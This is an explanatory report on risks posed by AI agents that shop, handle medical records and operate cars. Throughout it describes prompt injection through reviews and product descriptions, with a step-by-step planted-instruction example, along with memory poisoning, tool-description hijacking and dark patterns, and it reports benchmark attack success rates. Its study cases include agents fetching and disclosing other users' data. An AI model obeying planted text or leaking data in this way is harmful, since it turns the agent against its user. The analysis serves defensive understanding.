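# Security and Safety Risks of AI Agents in Retail, Healthcare and Cars

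## What do AI agents do in shops, clinics and cars?

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools to reach a goal, without a person approving each step. A tool is any function the agent can call to read or change something outside itself, such as a shop's checkout, a patient's medical record or a car's climate control. Most agents now on the market run on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots. As of 2026, companies are selling or testing agents that buy goods, run shops, phone patients, renew prescriptions and operate a car's controls.

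Researchers have not settled on one definition of an AI agent. In their survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) require an agent to have lasting objectives, plan over several steps and reflect on results, all under explicit human oversight. Oversight seems to be something a good agent should have, not part of what makes a system an agent. A system that buys things unsupervised is still an agent, and the lack of supervision makes it more worrying.

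### How an agent works

An agent runs in a loop. It observes, chooses an action, calls a tool and reads the result, then repeats these steps until it reaches the goal, gives up or has to ask someone.

OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a 2 December 2026 announcement about the company's personal agents, describes an agent that notices a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. The agent checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. In the loop, the agent first observes the price on a web page and, presumably, a receipt in the user's email. The model's next action is to open the shop's policy page. A browser tool fetches the page and returns its text to the model as a new observation. If the policy covers the purchase, the agent messages the user. If the user approves, the agent fills in the form, reads the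 confirmation and stops.

Four parts allow an AI agent to act, and Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, has all of them. The *model* takes in what the agent has observed and outputs the next action; Muse's model is Muse Spark. Muse's *tools* include a browser, email and a payment service that generates a one-time card, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). *Memory* is what the agent keeps between tasks, such as a friend's dietary restrictions, which Muse can recall before it sends dinner invitations. *Permissions* determine which tools the agent may use and what it may use them on. For example, a user can let Muse read email but not send it. A second agent, the Sentinel, runs on the same machine and must approve any action Muse takes before it reaches the internet.

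An AI agent does not always use the same underlying model. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, called Dots, send different tasks to different models to save computing power. Two tasks given to the same Dot may therefore run on different models, so testing only one model may miss problems with the other.

Qi and colleagues also write the loop in mathematical notation, which shows more clearly than the plain description that the agent acts on its observations and never directly on the facts. At time *t* the world is in some state *s*ₜ, which the agent usually cannot see in full. The agent receives an observation *o*ₜ, takes an action *a*ₜ, receives another observation, and so on. The whole sequence is called a trajectory. An out-of-date price, another patient's chart and a web page written to deceive the agent all reach it in the same way, as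 observations.

Errors can also accumulate over long tasks. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and the steps are independent. Its chance of completing a 50-step task without a mistake is then 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. Real agents don't fit this model exactly, because they repair some of their mistakes and build on others. Still, an error rate that is acceptable for single answers can be too high for a long task, and Qi and colleagues warn that a minor early error can cascade into a high-impact action.

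Some mistakes by chatbots that only answer questions hurt people, but only when someone acts on them, such as by taking the wrong dose or driving to a shop for a discount that doesn't exist. People are good at catching absurd errors but bad at catching plausible ones. An agent removes most of this human check. An attacker who misleads a chatbot gets misleading text, but the same trick on an agent with tools can lead to a leaked file or an irreversible action.

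### What companies have deployed by the end of 2026

Retail has the most visible agents. OpenAI launched Dots in September 2026 for people paying $100 a month, and opened them to its $20 subscribers on 2 December. A Dot can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts its user connects. Meta's AI assistant, Muse, had passed 11 million users in the US and Canada by early November, according to *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (Ingham, 2026).

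Both products currently stop and ask the user before they spend money. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that a Dot's user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves the purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint. The wallet then charges the card through a payment token, a stand-in that hides the real card details from the agent. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI commits to such a check for every purchase. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that on 2 December the wallet reached US subscribers on the $20 plan, and Dots gained the ability to sign in to websites through a password manager.

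A system that asks before every purchase still counts as an agent, because the user approves one step out of perhaps dozens. The user sees a basket and a total, but mostly doesn't see the pages the agent read or the offers it passed over.

The approval step may not last, either. OpenAI expects users to eventually hand over purchases entirely, within limits they set beforehand on spending, category or period. In October, Walmart announced that customers can require approval for every purchase or let an agent buy alone up to a spending limit, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026). As of 3 December, Amazon blocks outside shopping agents such as Muse, while Walmart admits those it has approved, according to International Business Times' *How America's Biggest Retailers Are Handling AI Agents* (2026). United Airlines announced its own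 restrictions in November.

Retailers also have their own agents. Walmart's assistant, Sparky, gained visual recognition and the ability to fill a shopping cart in time for the holidays (Silberstein, 2026, *Walmart ramps up Sparky features in time for the holidays*). A shopper can photograph a handwritten list and get back a filled cart. *Walmart's AI agent Sparky turns photos of handwritten lists into carts* (Rijo, 2026) gives an example worth $64.21. If the list names no brand, Sparky picks one. The shop's agent is then making a small decision with the money of a customer whose interests can differ from the shop's. A personal agent such as Muse is supposed to work for the buyer.

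Much of the work AI agents do in healthcare is clerical, and they do it inside systems that hold very sensitive data. Epic, a leading American supplier of hospital record software, announced three assistants in August 2025. One drafts notes and prepares orders for clinicians, one deals with patients, and one handles billing. In January 2026 Amazon's primary-care chain, One Medical, introduced an assistant that uses a member's medical record to answer questions, can book appointments, and is meant to pass the patient to a clinician when the symptoms call for one. That last function is a form of triage, which means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. Other companies, such as Hippocratic AI, sell voice agents that phone patients before an operation or after they leave hospital. Pilot projects in Utah go further and let AI systems renew some prescriptions.

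Cars contain two kinds of system that people often confuse. One is the assistant that the driver talks to. At the CES trade fair in January 2026, BMW presented an assistant for its iX3 that uses the technology of Alexa+, Amazon's language-model assistant, which can already order groceries and book tables in the home. The other kind drives the car. Waymo, a sister company of Google, has offered driverless rides to the public in Phoenix since 2020 and now offers them in several American cities. A self-driving system also fits the definition of an agent, because it observes through cameras and other sensors and uses the steering, brakes and motor as its tools. Carmakers are also testing humanoid robots in their factories. Mercedes-Benz, for example, has tested Apollo, built by the American company Apptronik.

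### Why driving levels do not measure agency

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 0 the human does all the driving, though the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency. At Level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed. At Level 2 it handles both, but the driver must watch the road throughout. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is Level 2, despite its name. At Level 3 the car drives itself in limited conditions, and the driver may look away but must take over when the car requests it. At Level 4 no human has to take over as long as the car stays within its set area and conditions. Waymo's taxis are Level 4. Level 5 has no limits on place or conditions.

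The SAE levels describe who drives, who watches the road and who takes over when something fails. In 2025 the Financial Times used them to grade the autonomy of AI agents of every sort, but they are the wrong way to judge a car's assistant because they don't cover its tools and permissions. A Level 0 car might have an assistant that reads the driver's messages, opens the garage and pays for parking, while the assistant in a Level 4 taxi might only be able to change the music. The first assistant is far more of an agent, and a stranger who gained control of it could do things unrelated to driving, such as opening the garage.

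### Accidents and attacks

Three concerns come up in every sector. The most obvious is harmful outputs and actions, such as ordering the wrong item, giving a patient bad advice or braking for no reason on a motorway. The second is the exposure of personal data. An agent is useful largely because it can read a mailbox, a medical chart or a record of journeys, but it may pass anything it reads to the wrong person. Memory increases this risk because details kept for later tasks can also leak. The third is manipulation by attackers, who may hijack an agent through, for example, prompt injection, which is text written to override the instructions the model should follow.

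These categories overlap. Manipulation usually causes harm through a bad action or a leak, but either can also happen without an attacker.

This is the difference between safety and security. Here, safety concerns harm without an adversary, and security concerns harm caused by one. Engineers have often handled the two in separate departments, but in agents they quickly overlap. Suppose a clinic's agent sometimes confuses two patients who have the same name. This is a safety fault, because sooner or later the agent will send test results to the wrong person without anyone intending it. If somebody learns of the fault and registers under a neighbour's name to get the neighbour's results, it becomes a security hole, even though the software has not changed.

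A better identity check would deal with both cases. Measuring the risk is harder, because accidents and deliberate attacks need different measures. If the agent mixes up one letter in 10,000 in ordinary use, the clinic may well accept that error rate. A low average rate is evidence about safety, but it gives the clinic almost no protection against the dishonest neighbour, who deliberately sets up the case in which the agent fails. Evidence about security has to come from people who are trying to make the system fail.

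### Refunds, records and collisions

The sectors also differ in how much damage people can undo. In retail, the loss is mostly money, and a shop can usually refund a purchase. Muse's payment service covers lost and damaged items and offers no-fee returns on eligible purchases, and OpenAI says its wallet preserves the card's existing protections for eligible disputes. Not every purchase or dispute is eligible, and some purchases, such as a non-refundable flight, are hard to undo.

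A bank can replace a stolen card number in a few days, but nobody can make a medical record private again once the wrong person has read it. A car collision is worse because it can cause injuries that an insurance payment can't reverse.

The ranking is rough, because whether an action can be undone depends more on the action than on the sector. A clinic can rebook an appointment that its agent got wrong, and a driver can turn the heating back down. But if a shopping agent gives away its user's home address, the leak is as permanent as one from a hospital. Prescriptions fall in between, since a pharmacist or the patient can catch a wrong renewal before the patient takes the pill.

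Time matters as much as reversibility, and it limits where the approval requests that Dots and Muse now rely on can work. A shopper can spend a minute looking over a basket, and a pharmacist can hold a doubtful prescription until the afternoon. A car at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 28 metres every second, which leaves no time to ask for approval.

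## How can text that an agent reads take control of it?

A shopping agent has to read pages written by strangers, some of whom want to influence what it does. Language models cannot reliably tell a stranger's text from their user's instructions, and attackers exploit this through prompt injection, which means putting instructions in text the agent will read.

Before each step, the software around the model joins the developer's standing instructions, the list of tools, the user's request and whatever the agent has read so far into one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model calculates which token is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats until it has written a reply or a tool call. If *d* is the developer's text, *u* the user's request and *w* a web page, the probability of an action *a* is P(*a* | *d*, *u*, *w*), so a change in *w* can shift that probability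 just as a change in *u* can.

Developers put markers around each kind of text and train models to give the user's words priority over a web page's. This helps a lot, but the markers are tokens in the same sequence as the text they mark, and the priority is a learned tendency that nothing enforces. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that a model has no internal distinction between instructions and data and only predicts the next token.

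### Why the fix for databases does not carry over

Programmers have met a similar problem before. Many websites query their databases in a language called SQL. A careless site builds its query by pasting in whatever the visitor typed, such as a surname. A visitor who types SQL instead can get the database to run it, and so read or change other people's records.

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The site sends the database a command with a blank in it, and sends the surname separately. The database treats whatever goes in the blank as a value and never as part of the command, so it doesn't run any SQL entered as a surname. According to David C, SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites.

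A language model has no equivalent of the blank. It has to process the words of reviews to compare them, and it does so with the same machinery that processes the user's words. Better labels also wouldn't settle whether the agent should act on a sentence that came from an email, because someone who asks an agent to deal with the requests in their inbox wants it to follow instructions that other people wrote.

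### A planted sentence, step by step

Suppose a user asks a shopping agent to put a well-reviewed kettle for under $40 in the basket. One review on the shop's site contains a planted request for any AI assistant reading it to add a rubber duck as well.

1. The agent calls its browser tool, which fetches the product page, reviews included.
2. The software adds the page's text to the sequence, after the user's request. The sequence now contains a request for a kettle and a request for a duck.
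3. The model calculates the next tokens. Without the planted sentence they would probably begin a comparison of kettles. The sentence makes another continuation more likely, namely a call to the basket tool with the duck's product number.
4. If the model produces that call, ordinary software carries it out. The call has the right form and the user is signed in, so the software has no reason to stop.
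5. The shop's confirmation comes back as a new observation. The duck is now part of the record of the task, and later steps may build on it.

A user approving the purchase in Dots or Muse would probably notice the duck, but might not notice a worse kettle. Purchase approval does not protect against a forwarded email.

### What the attacker has to control

The duck is an example of *indirect prompt injection*, in which the attacker controls only something the agent will read, such as a review, an email or a document. The attacker doesn't need an account or any contact with the victim. In *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider this kind of attacker the most constrained, but highly realistic.

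*Direct prompt injection* requires the attacker to control the agent's user input. Often the attacker is the user. For example, a customer may try to get a shop's agent to break its discount rules, in which case the shop is the victim.

*Memory poisoning* means planting false or hostile content in what an agent stores, so that it affects later tasks. A false note about the user's home address could go unused for weeks, then misdirect a delivery or a drive home. Kim and colleagues class this as an attack by someone with access to the agent's internals, which they think less practical. That seems to understate the risk, because *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Dong and colleagues in which the attacker could plant hostile memories just by sending the agent queries. An agent that saves notes from web pages presumably gives the same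 opportunity to anyone who writes one of those pages.

*Misleading tool descriptions* can make an agent choose the wrong tool. Each tool comes with a short text explaining its use, which is also part of the sequence. In *Breaking MCP with Function Hijacking Attacks*, by Belkhiter, Zizzo and colleagues (2026), the attacker controlled only one tool's description. An optimisation program found strings of characters that, when added to the description, made a model choose that tool even for unrelated requests. Across four models, the attack worked on 62.5% to 81.9% of requests not used in the optimisation.

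Those models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and the attack generally needs access to the model's inner workings. When Belkhiter and colleagues tried the same strings on other models, the success rate fell to between 11.2% and 27.6%. The experiment shows that the attack can work, but it is weak evidence about large commercial models.

The *confused deputy*, a concept from older computer security, explains why all these attacks can do so much damage. A deputy is a trusted program with wide permissions, and an attacker who lacks those permissions tricks it into using them on the attacker's behalf. To do this, the attacker only needs to control something the deputy handles. Engineers can fix an ordinary program by making it check who is behind each request. But in an agent, requests from the user and from strangers have already merged into one sequence by the time the model calls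 a tool, which is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable".

In July 2026, four research teams successfully attacked AI agents within ten days, each using a different method. One team poisoned an agent's memory. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) traces all four attacks to agents' failure to separate data from instructions. Other attacks contain no instructions, so they can work even on agents without this flaw. For example, a seller can mislead an agent by posting a false "was $90" price.

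### How often attacks succeed

Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets what they wanted. Some instead report the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts. A rate means little unless the reader knows how many attempts were made and who wrote the attacks.

The security company Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to hijack agents, and collects the attacks that work against several models. Its current test has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives that model's results, along with results from Shade, a Gray Swan program that learns to attack by trial and error. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests with GPT-Red, the company's own automated attacker. PromptArmor, a security vendor with a commercial interest in alarming figures, runs *FrontierBreach*,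 a test that hides attacks in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio.

| Test | Model | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, reported by Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 / 10 / 15 | 0.1% / 0.7% / 1.0% |
| Gray Swan, reported by Anthropic | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 15 | 9.2% |
| GPT-Red, indirect attacks, reported by OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | average per attempt | 0.21% |
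| FrontierBreach, by PromptArmor | Gemini 4 Carbon | *k* = 5 | 2.4% |
| FrontierBreach, by PromptArmor | GPT-6 Astra | *k* = 5 | 7.6% |
| FrontierBreach, by PromptArmor | Claude Fable 5.2 | *k* = 5 | 10.0% |
| FrontierBreach, by PromptArmor | Grok 4.5 | *k* = 5 | 91.4% |
| Shade, stronger version, coding tasks, reported by Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 200 per scenario | 56.87% of attempts, 38 of 40 scenarios |

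GPT-6 Astra's rate is about 36 times as high in PromptArmor's test as in OpenAI's. Both results could be right, since the tests use different attacks and tasks and may count attempts differently. The rankings also differ. Claude models beat all their rivals in the Gray Swan results, but two Gemini models and GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 in FrontierBreach. This is partly because Gray Swan's comparison used older rivals. The margins of error for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 also overlap.

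The high success rate in the last row comes from a set-up that Anthropic calls highly permissive. Shade trained on the same 40 scenarios that it then attacked, and the model ran without its usual extra safeguards. Real attackers seldom know their target so well or get 200 tries without anyone noticing. With detectors that inspect incoming text switched on, the success rate fell to 12.8% of attempts, although Shade still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

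In that test, Shade succeeded against Fable 5.1 only when a safety filter had passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijack. An agent that uses several models can be as easy to hijack as the most vulnerable of them.

None of these figures is the probability that a given user will suffer an attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* makes this point about OpenAI's numbers. The probability also depends on how many hostile pages the agent meets, which a laboratory test can't measure.

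### Why the rates fall but stay above zero

The failure rate on OpenAI's indirect attacks fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI attributes this to adversarial training, in which GPT-Red keeps producing attacks and the company trains the model to resist them while still finishing the legitimate task.

Such training makes a model less likely to follow a planted instruction, but it can only use a sample of the endless ways to phrase one. When Gray Swan trained Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, Shade's success rate against an unchanged Claude Opus 5 in coding tasks rose from 2.68% to 90.93%.

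A fixed test can become outdated in the same way. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives a Gray Swan attack success rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts. Anthropic's September card gives 4.8% for the same model, after the test was expanded by nine scenarios and 670 attacks.

Training agents on more examples of attacks does not always help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that doing so left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times.

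The risk also depends on the interface the agent uses. In the Gray Swan test, attackers had a 4.1% chance of success within 15 attempts when Fable 5.1 operated a graphical screen, and 0.0% when it called tools directly. An average of the two would be misleading for anyone planning to use only one.

### A hundred hostile pages

Even a small hijack rate adds up over many pages. If each hostile page independently has probability *p* of hijacking an agent, the chance of at least one hijacking in *n* such pages is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1% and *n* at 100, that is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Cutting *p* to 0.1% lowers the chance to about 10% over 100 pages, but over 1,000 pages it is again about 63%.

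In tests, repeated attacks succeed less often than they would if each attempt were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on that model, released in 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the rate would be 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. Some situations are probably easy to attack and others nearly impossible, so early attempts succeed in the easy ones and later attempts add less. VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical screen, where the success rate was 17.8% with one attempt and 78.6% with 200, compared with nearly 100% if the attempts were independent.

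So the formula tends to overstate what an attacker gains by repeating the same few tricks. It can also understate the danger, because a determined attacker learns from failures, and later attempts may be much better than the first.

Independence also fails when many people use the same model. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends one email to a thousand inboxes. At a 1% success rate, independence would mean that each email hijacks about ten agents. If the agents are near-copies, the same average could instead mean that one email in a hundred hijacks all thousand agents and the rest hijack none. A hospital group or retailer that runs one agent everywhere has to plan for an attack that hijacks every copy at once.

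### A permanent flaw or a tolerable risk?

David C expects that prompt injection will never be eliminated the way parameterised queries eliminated SQL injection, because language models inherently lack a reliable separation between instructions and data. Xu and colleagues take a similar view, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

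Browser tests give some reason for optimism. No attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. In Anthropic's later browser test, none succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 110 scenarios, with safeguards that check both incoming text and outgoing actions. These results are good evidence that old attacks stop working, but weaker evidence about new ones, because Anthropic developed the later test's attacks against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, and then reused them.

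The two views are more similar than they sound. David C tells companies to assume that some injections will succeed, to limit what a hijacked agent can do, and to avoid language models where the remaining risk is too high. The optimists accept a low rate of successful attacks if the possible harm is small. In both views, an agent's permissions matter at least as much as how often attacks on it succeed in tests. A 1% attack success rate may be acceptable for an agent that can only fill a basket for its user to check, but it is much harder to accept for one that can send out medical records.

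## Can a shopping agent be turned against its user?

Attackers can easily plant text in shops, because almost anybody can write a review and sellers write their own product descriptions. In one large test, such text turned agents built on 2025 models against their users about half the time. Newer models are harder to hijack, but a seller can also mislead an agent without giving it any instructions, and a signed payment doesn't show whether the agent was misled.

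### A test shop with hostile reviews

*Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents StakeBench, a test that uses a working imitation of an online shop, where an agent can search, fill a basket, check out and manage orders. Attackers can post reviews with ratings and edit a seller's product data, but they can't tamper with the shop's software, the agent's instructions or the browser. Real reviewers and sellers have roughly these powers, so the results are more relevant to real shops than those of a test in which the attacker can rewrite whole pages.

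Wang and colleagues wrote 22 attack templates and fitted each to 12 product categories, which gives 264 cases. Thirteen templates are indirect injections, and the other nine are direct injections included only for comparison. The researchers ran each case three times on every combination of two browser agents (NanoBrowser and BrowserUse) and two models (GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash), for a total of 3,168 runs.

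| Agent | Model | Indirect attack succeeded | User's task disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoBrowser | GPT-5 | 41.67% | 22.86% |
| NanoBrowser | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.59% | 36.97% |
| BrowserUse | GPT-5 | 52.99% | 19.23% |
| BrowserUse | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.85% | 45.30% |

Switching from GPT-5 to Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the attackers' success rate by 27 percentage points on NanoBrowser, but by less than one point on BrowserUse. A model's score in one agent is therefore a poor guide to its score in another, so companies need to test the complete product.

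GPT-5 also judged whether each attack had worked. It agreed with human annotators on about 91% of the runs they checked. Errors on that scale could change the measured success rates by several percentage points, but a rate of 40% would still not be negligible.

### Attacks that leave the task intact

Wang and colleagues recorded separately whether the attacker got what they wanted and whether the user's own task suffered. They use the term "stealthy parasitism" for attacks that succeed while the user's task still completes, as when a planted review leads the agent to buy a worse kettle.

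The attacks on users tried to extract personal or payment data, induce purchases or tamper with orders. They succeeded in 49.54% of runs on NanoBrowser and 50.46% on BrowserUse, but disrupted the user's task in fewer than 19%. Even if every disrupted run was also a successful attack, the attack succeeded without disrupting the task in at least 31% of all runs (49.54 minus 18.52, for NanoBrowser). Attacks on other sellers, such as malicious cancellations, succeeded slightly more often and disrupted the user's task about twice as often.

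An attack works far better when its goal is close to what the user wanted. Wang and colleagues varied the goal of one purchase-inducing attack. On BrowserUse, it succeeded in 70.83% of runs when the attacker's product belonged to the category the user had asked for, 30.56% when it belonged to another category, and 5.56% when the attacker wanted something other than a purchase. The corresponding figures for NanoBrowser were 79.17%, 27.78% and 27.78%. This makes purchase approval a weaker safeguard, because users are least likely to notice the same-category substitutions that agents are worst at resisting.

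GPT-5 seemed to compare reviews with their ratings. When the researchers gave a hostile review a rating that contradicted it, the success rate of an order-cancelling attack fell from 55.56% to 19.44%. The rate stayed at 86.11% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. But an attacker who writes the review also sets the rating, and can make the two match.

False claims in a product image can also sway a shopping agent. In a small experiment, agents chose among three pack sizes of Diet Pepsi. They chose the 15-pack 10% of the time at first, and 76.67% of the time after the researchers added false promotional claims to its image and left all other text on the page unchanged. When the page also showed a low rating for the 15-pack, they chose it 23.33% of the time.

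StakeBench covers one shop, two agents and two older models, and it tests no defences. Nobody appears to have published StakeBench results for current models such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra. Recent Claude and GPT models had low hijack rates in the Gray Swan and OpenAI tests, which suggests they would do much better on StakeBench, but those tests use different tasks and attacks.

Wang and colleagues argue that their attack success rates are, if anything, a lower bound for more capable agents, which would reach the planted text more often. When they started BrowserUse directly at the text instead of at the shop's homepage, the success rate rose from 70.8% to 97.2%, apparently because the agent no longer failed before reaching it. But the argument holds only if newer models are just as likely to follow the text once they reach it, and adversarial training has made them less likely to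 do so.

### Deception without hidden commands

A filter that looks for planted instructions would miss *dark patterns*, which are page designs that trick visitors into doing things they didn't intend. Many websites use them. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (Shi, Fang and Chen, 2026) introduces WebDecept, a tool that inserts seven such patterns into a test shop while an agent is using it.

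The researchers tested five agents, each on 45 shopping tasks with every pattern. Each agent did all the tasks twice, once with only a warning that websites might be untrustworthy and once with explicit rules, such as checking the basket for items the user hadn't requested and checking that the total matched the prices. An agent failed if it clicked on the deceptive element, or went on to pay with an unwanted item in the basket or a wrong total. The table shows failure rates for two of the agents, with the warning first and the rules second, counting only runs that reached the deception.

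| Pattern | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pop-up with a false offer | 0% / 0% | 62% / 41% |
| Pop-up written to suit the user's request | 2% / 0% | 100% / 89% |
| Banner with a false offer | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Banner written to suit the user's request | 0% / 0% | 0% / 7% |
| Link that leads to the wrong place | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Unrequested item in the basket | 100% / 11% | 100% / 27% |
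| Total 20% too high | 100% / 100% | 100% / 90% |

The inflated total is the most worrying result. With only the warning, all five agents paid every time. With an explicit rule to check the total, they still paid in 75% to 100% of cases. GPT-5.1 caught the problem more often when the total was 50% or 100% too high, so a careful attacker would overcharge by less. This failure is easy to prevent, because a few lines of code can add up the basket and check the total.

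The rules worked much better against unrequested items, cutting GPT-5.1's failure rate from 100% to 11%. However, this improvement came mostly from the model abandoning tasks, and the share it completed fell from 53% to 9%. It sometimes removed the item and finished the purchase, which is presumably what a user would want.

The link test was harsh because Shi and colleagues altered the link that the agent needed next. Agents received both a screenshot and a text version of the page, and the change appeared only in the text.

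*How Dark Patterns Manipulate Web Agents* also reports that dark patterns steered agents to harmful outcomes more than 70% of the time across 700 web tasks. Specialised defences help only partly. The one in *Don't Click That* (Zhang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) cut agents' susceptibility to deceptive pages by 53.8%. Shi and colleagues used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may well be better at checking arithmetic. But training against prompt injection wouldn't necessarily help agents catch a wrong total, because a wrong total contains no instruction to resist.

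### Position, badges and wording

Some influences on an agent aren't dishonest. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop that showed eight products in two rows of four, and had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each choose one. They created 500 versions of the page for each of eight product categories, shuffling the positions and varying the prices, ratings and review counts. They also assigned badges at random, so any extra sales came from the badge and not from the quality of the product.

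The researchers then fitted a standard model of choice. Each product *j* gets a score *U*ⱼ, which adds up the effects of its position, badges, price and reviews, and the probability that the agent picks it is

P(*j*) = exp(*U*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*U*ₖ),

where the sum runs over all eight products. With Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge from the shop added 1.06 to a product's score. A product that the agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time then has a probability of 0.1 × e^1.06 / (0.1 × e^1.06 + 0.9), or about 24%. The same badge raised the probability to about 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In terms of price, a seller with the badge could charge Claude Sonnet 4 almost twice as much without losing sales. A "Sponsored" label had the opposite effect, though a small one, lowering 10% to about 8% or 9%.

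A product's position mattered about as much. All three models favored the top row, but they differed in which columns they favored. With Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made the agent about five times as likely to choose it. Telling the agent to ignore position made little difference, and the bias remained when the agent received a plain list of product data instead of a web page. When Google updated Gemini 2.5 Flash from its preview version, the model's bias switched from the bottom row to the top. An update like this could suddenly raise or lower a seller's sales even if the seller changed nothing.

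Sellers can also tailor product descriptions to the buying agent. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI model rewrite one product's description this way, without inventing any features. The rewrite made no statistically significant difference in three-quarters of the experiments but produced large gains in the others, including 23.6 percentage points for an iPhone case when Gemini 2.5 Flash was the buying agent.

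The study did not compare agents with people, so it does not show that agents shop worse than people do. People also trust badges and favour products at the top of a page. The agents in the study worked from a vague request and did not open any product pages. Users who care about price can tell the agent so, and in the study this made the models more sensitive to price and weakened the badge's effect. But a seller who finds wording that works on a popular agent can use it on all of that agent's users.

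### How an agent pays

Card payment systems are normally designed for a person at the checkout. In September 2025 Google released the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of rules for purchases made through AI agents. Mastercard, American Express and PayPal were among the contributors, according to American Banker's *Amex tries to 'grease the skids' for agentic commerce*.

AP2 relies on *payment mandates*, which are cryptographically signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy. To sign a record, the user's device combines it with a secret key to produce a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if somebody has changed even one character of the record. Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, describe how a purchase works when the user is present:

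1. The user asks for something, such as running shoes under $100. The shopping agent writes this up as an *intent mandate*, and the user approves it.
2. The shopping agent sends the criteria to the shop's agent, which returns a list of products. The shopping agent ranks them, and one goes forward.
3. The user logs in. A separate agent, the credentials provider, supplies the delivery address and payment details, and the shop's agent works out the final price with tax and shipping.
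4. These details go into a *cart mandate*, which the user reviews and approves.
5. The user signs a third record, which AP2 itself calls the *payment mandate*, to authorise the transfer of money.
6. The shop's payment processor checks the signature, may ask for a one-time code, and takes the payment.

Other companies have their own schemes. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe developed the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025 with a feature for buying things inside ChatGPT. According to the Open Bank Project, Mastercard introduced "agentic tokens" in April 2025, which are similar to the payment tokens in OpenAI's wallet. EMVCo, the standards body for card payments, published a draft framework for agent payments in September 2026. Digital Transactions' *EMVCo’s Effort to Reinforce Trust in Card-Based Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that the framework focuses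 on purchases where the user's intent "needs to be managed over time". This is harder than handling a single checkout because the user may give an instruction days before the agent acts on it.

### What a signature proves

A valid signature on a cart mandate proves that someone holding the user's key approved that exact cart and that nobody has altered it since. A shop therefore can't quietly raise the price after approval, and a user can't easily deny having agreed to the purchase. But the signature doesn't verify step 2, where the agent decided which products to put forward. If a hostile product description influenced that decision, the user signs a cart that the attacker helped to choose, and the cart still passes every later check.

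Debi and colleagues tested this by building a shopping system to AP2's specification, with all four of its agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their test user always wanted basketball shoes for outdoor use. With honest product descriptions, the system gave sensible rankings in all ten trials, apart from a minor glitch in one. When the researchers planted an instruction in one product's description, the system ranked that product first in all ten trials. In six, the ranking clearly contradicted something the user had asked for, such as a particular brand. In the other four, the product partly matched the request, so it is less clear how much the attack mattered.

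The researchers also played a dishonest customer who tried to access other people's accounts. In two of ten trials the system disclosed another user's data, and in three more it partially attempted to. In one typical failure, the agent accepted the attacker's claim to be someone else and fetched that person's details without checking again.

Ten trials is a very small sample. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56% for the rate of leaks, and from about 69% to 100% for the rate of manipulated rankings. The model is also old, and the first test measured only which product ranked first. A user who wanted one brand and saw another in the cart might well have refused to sign.

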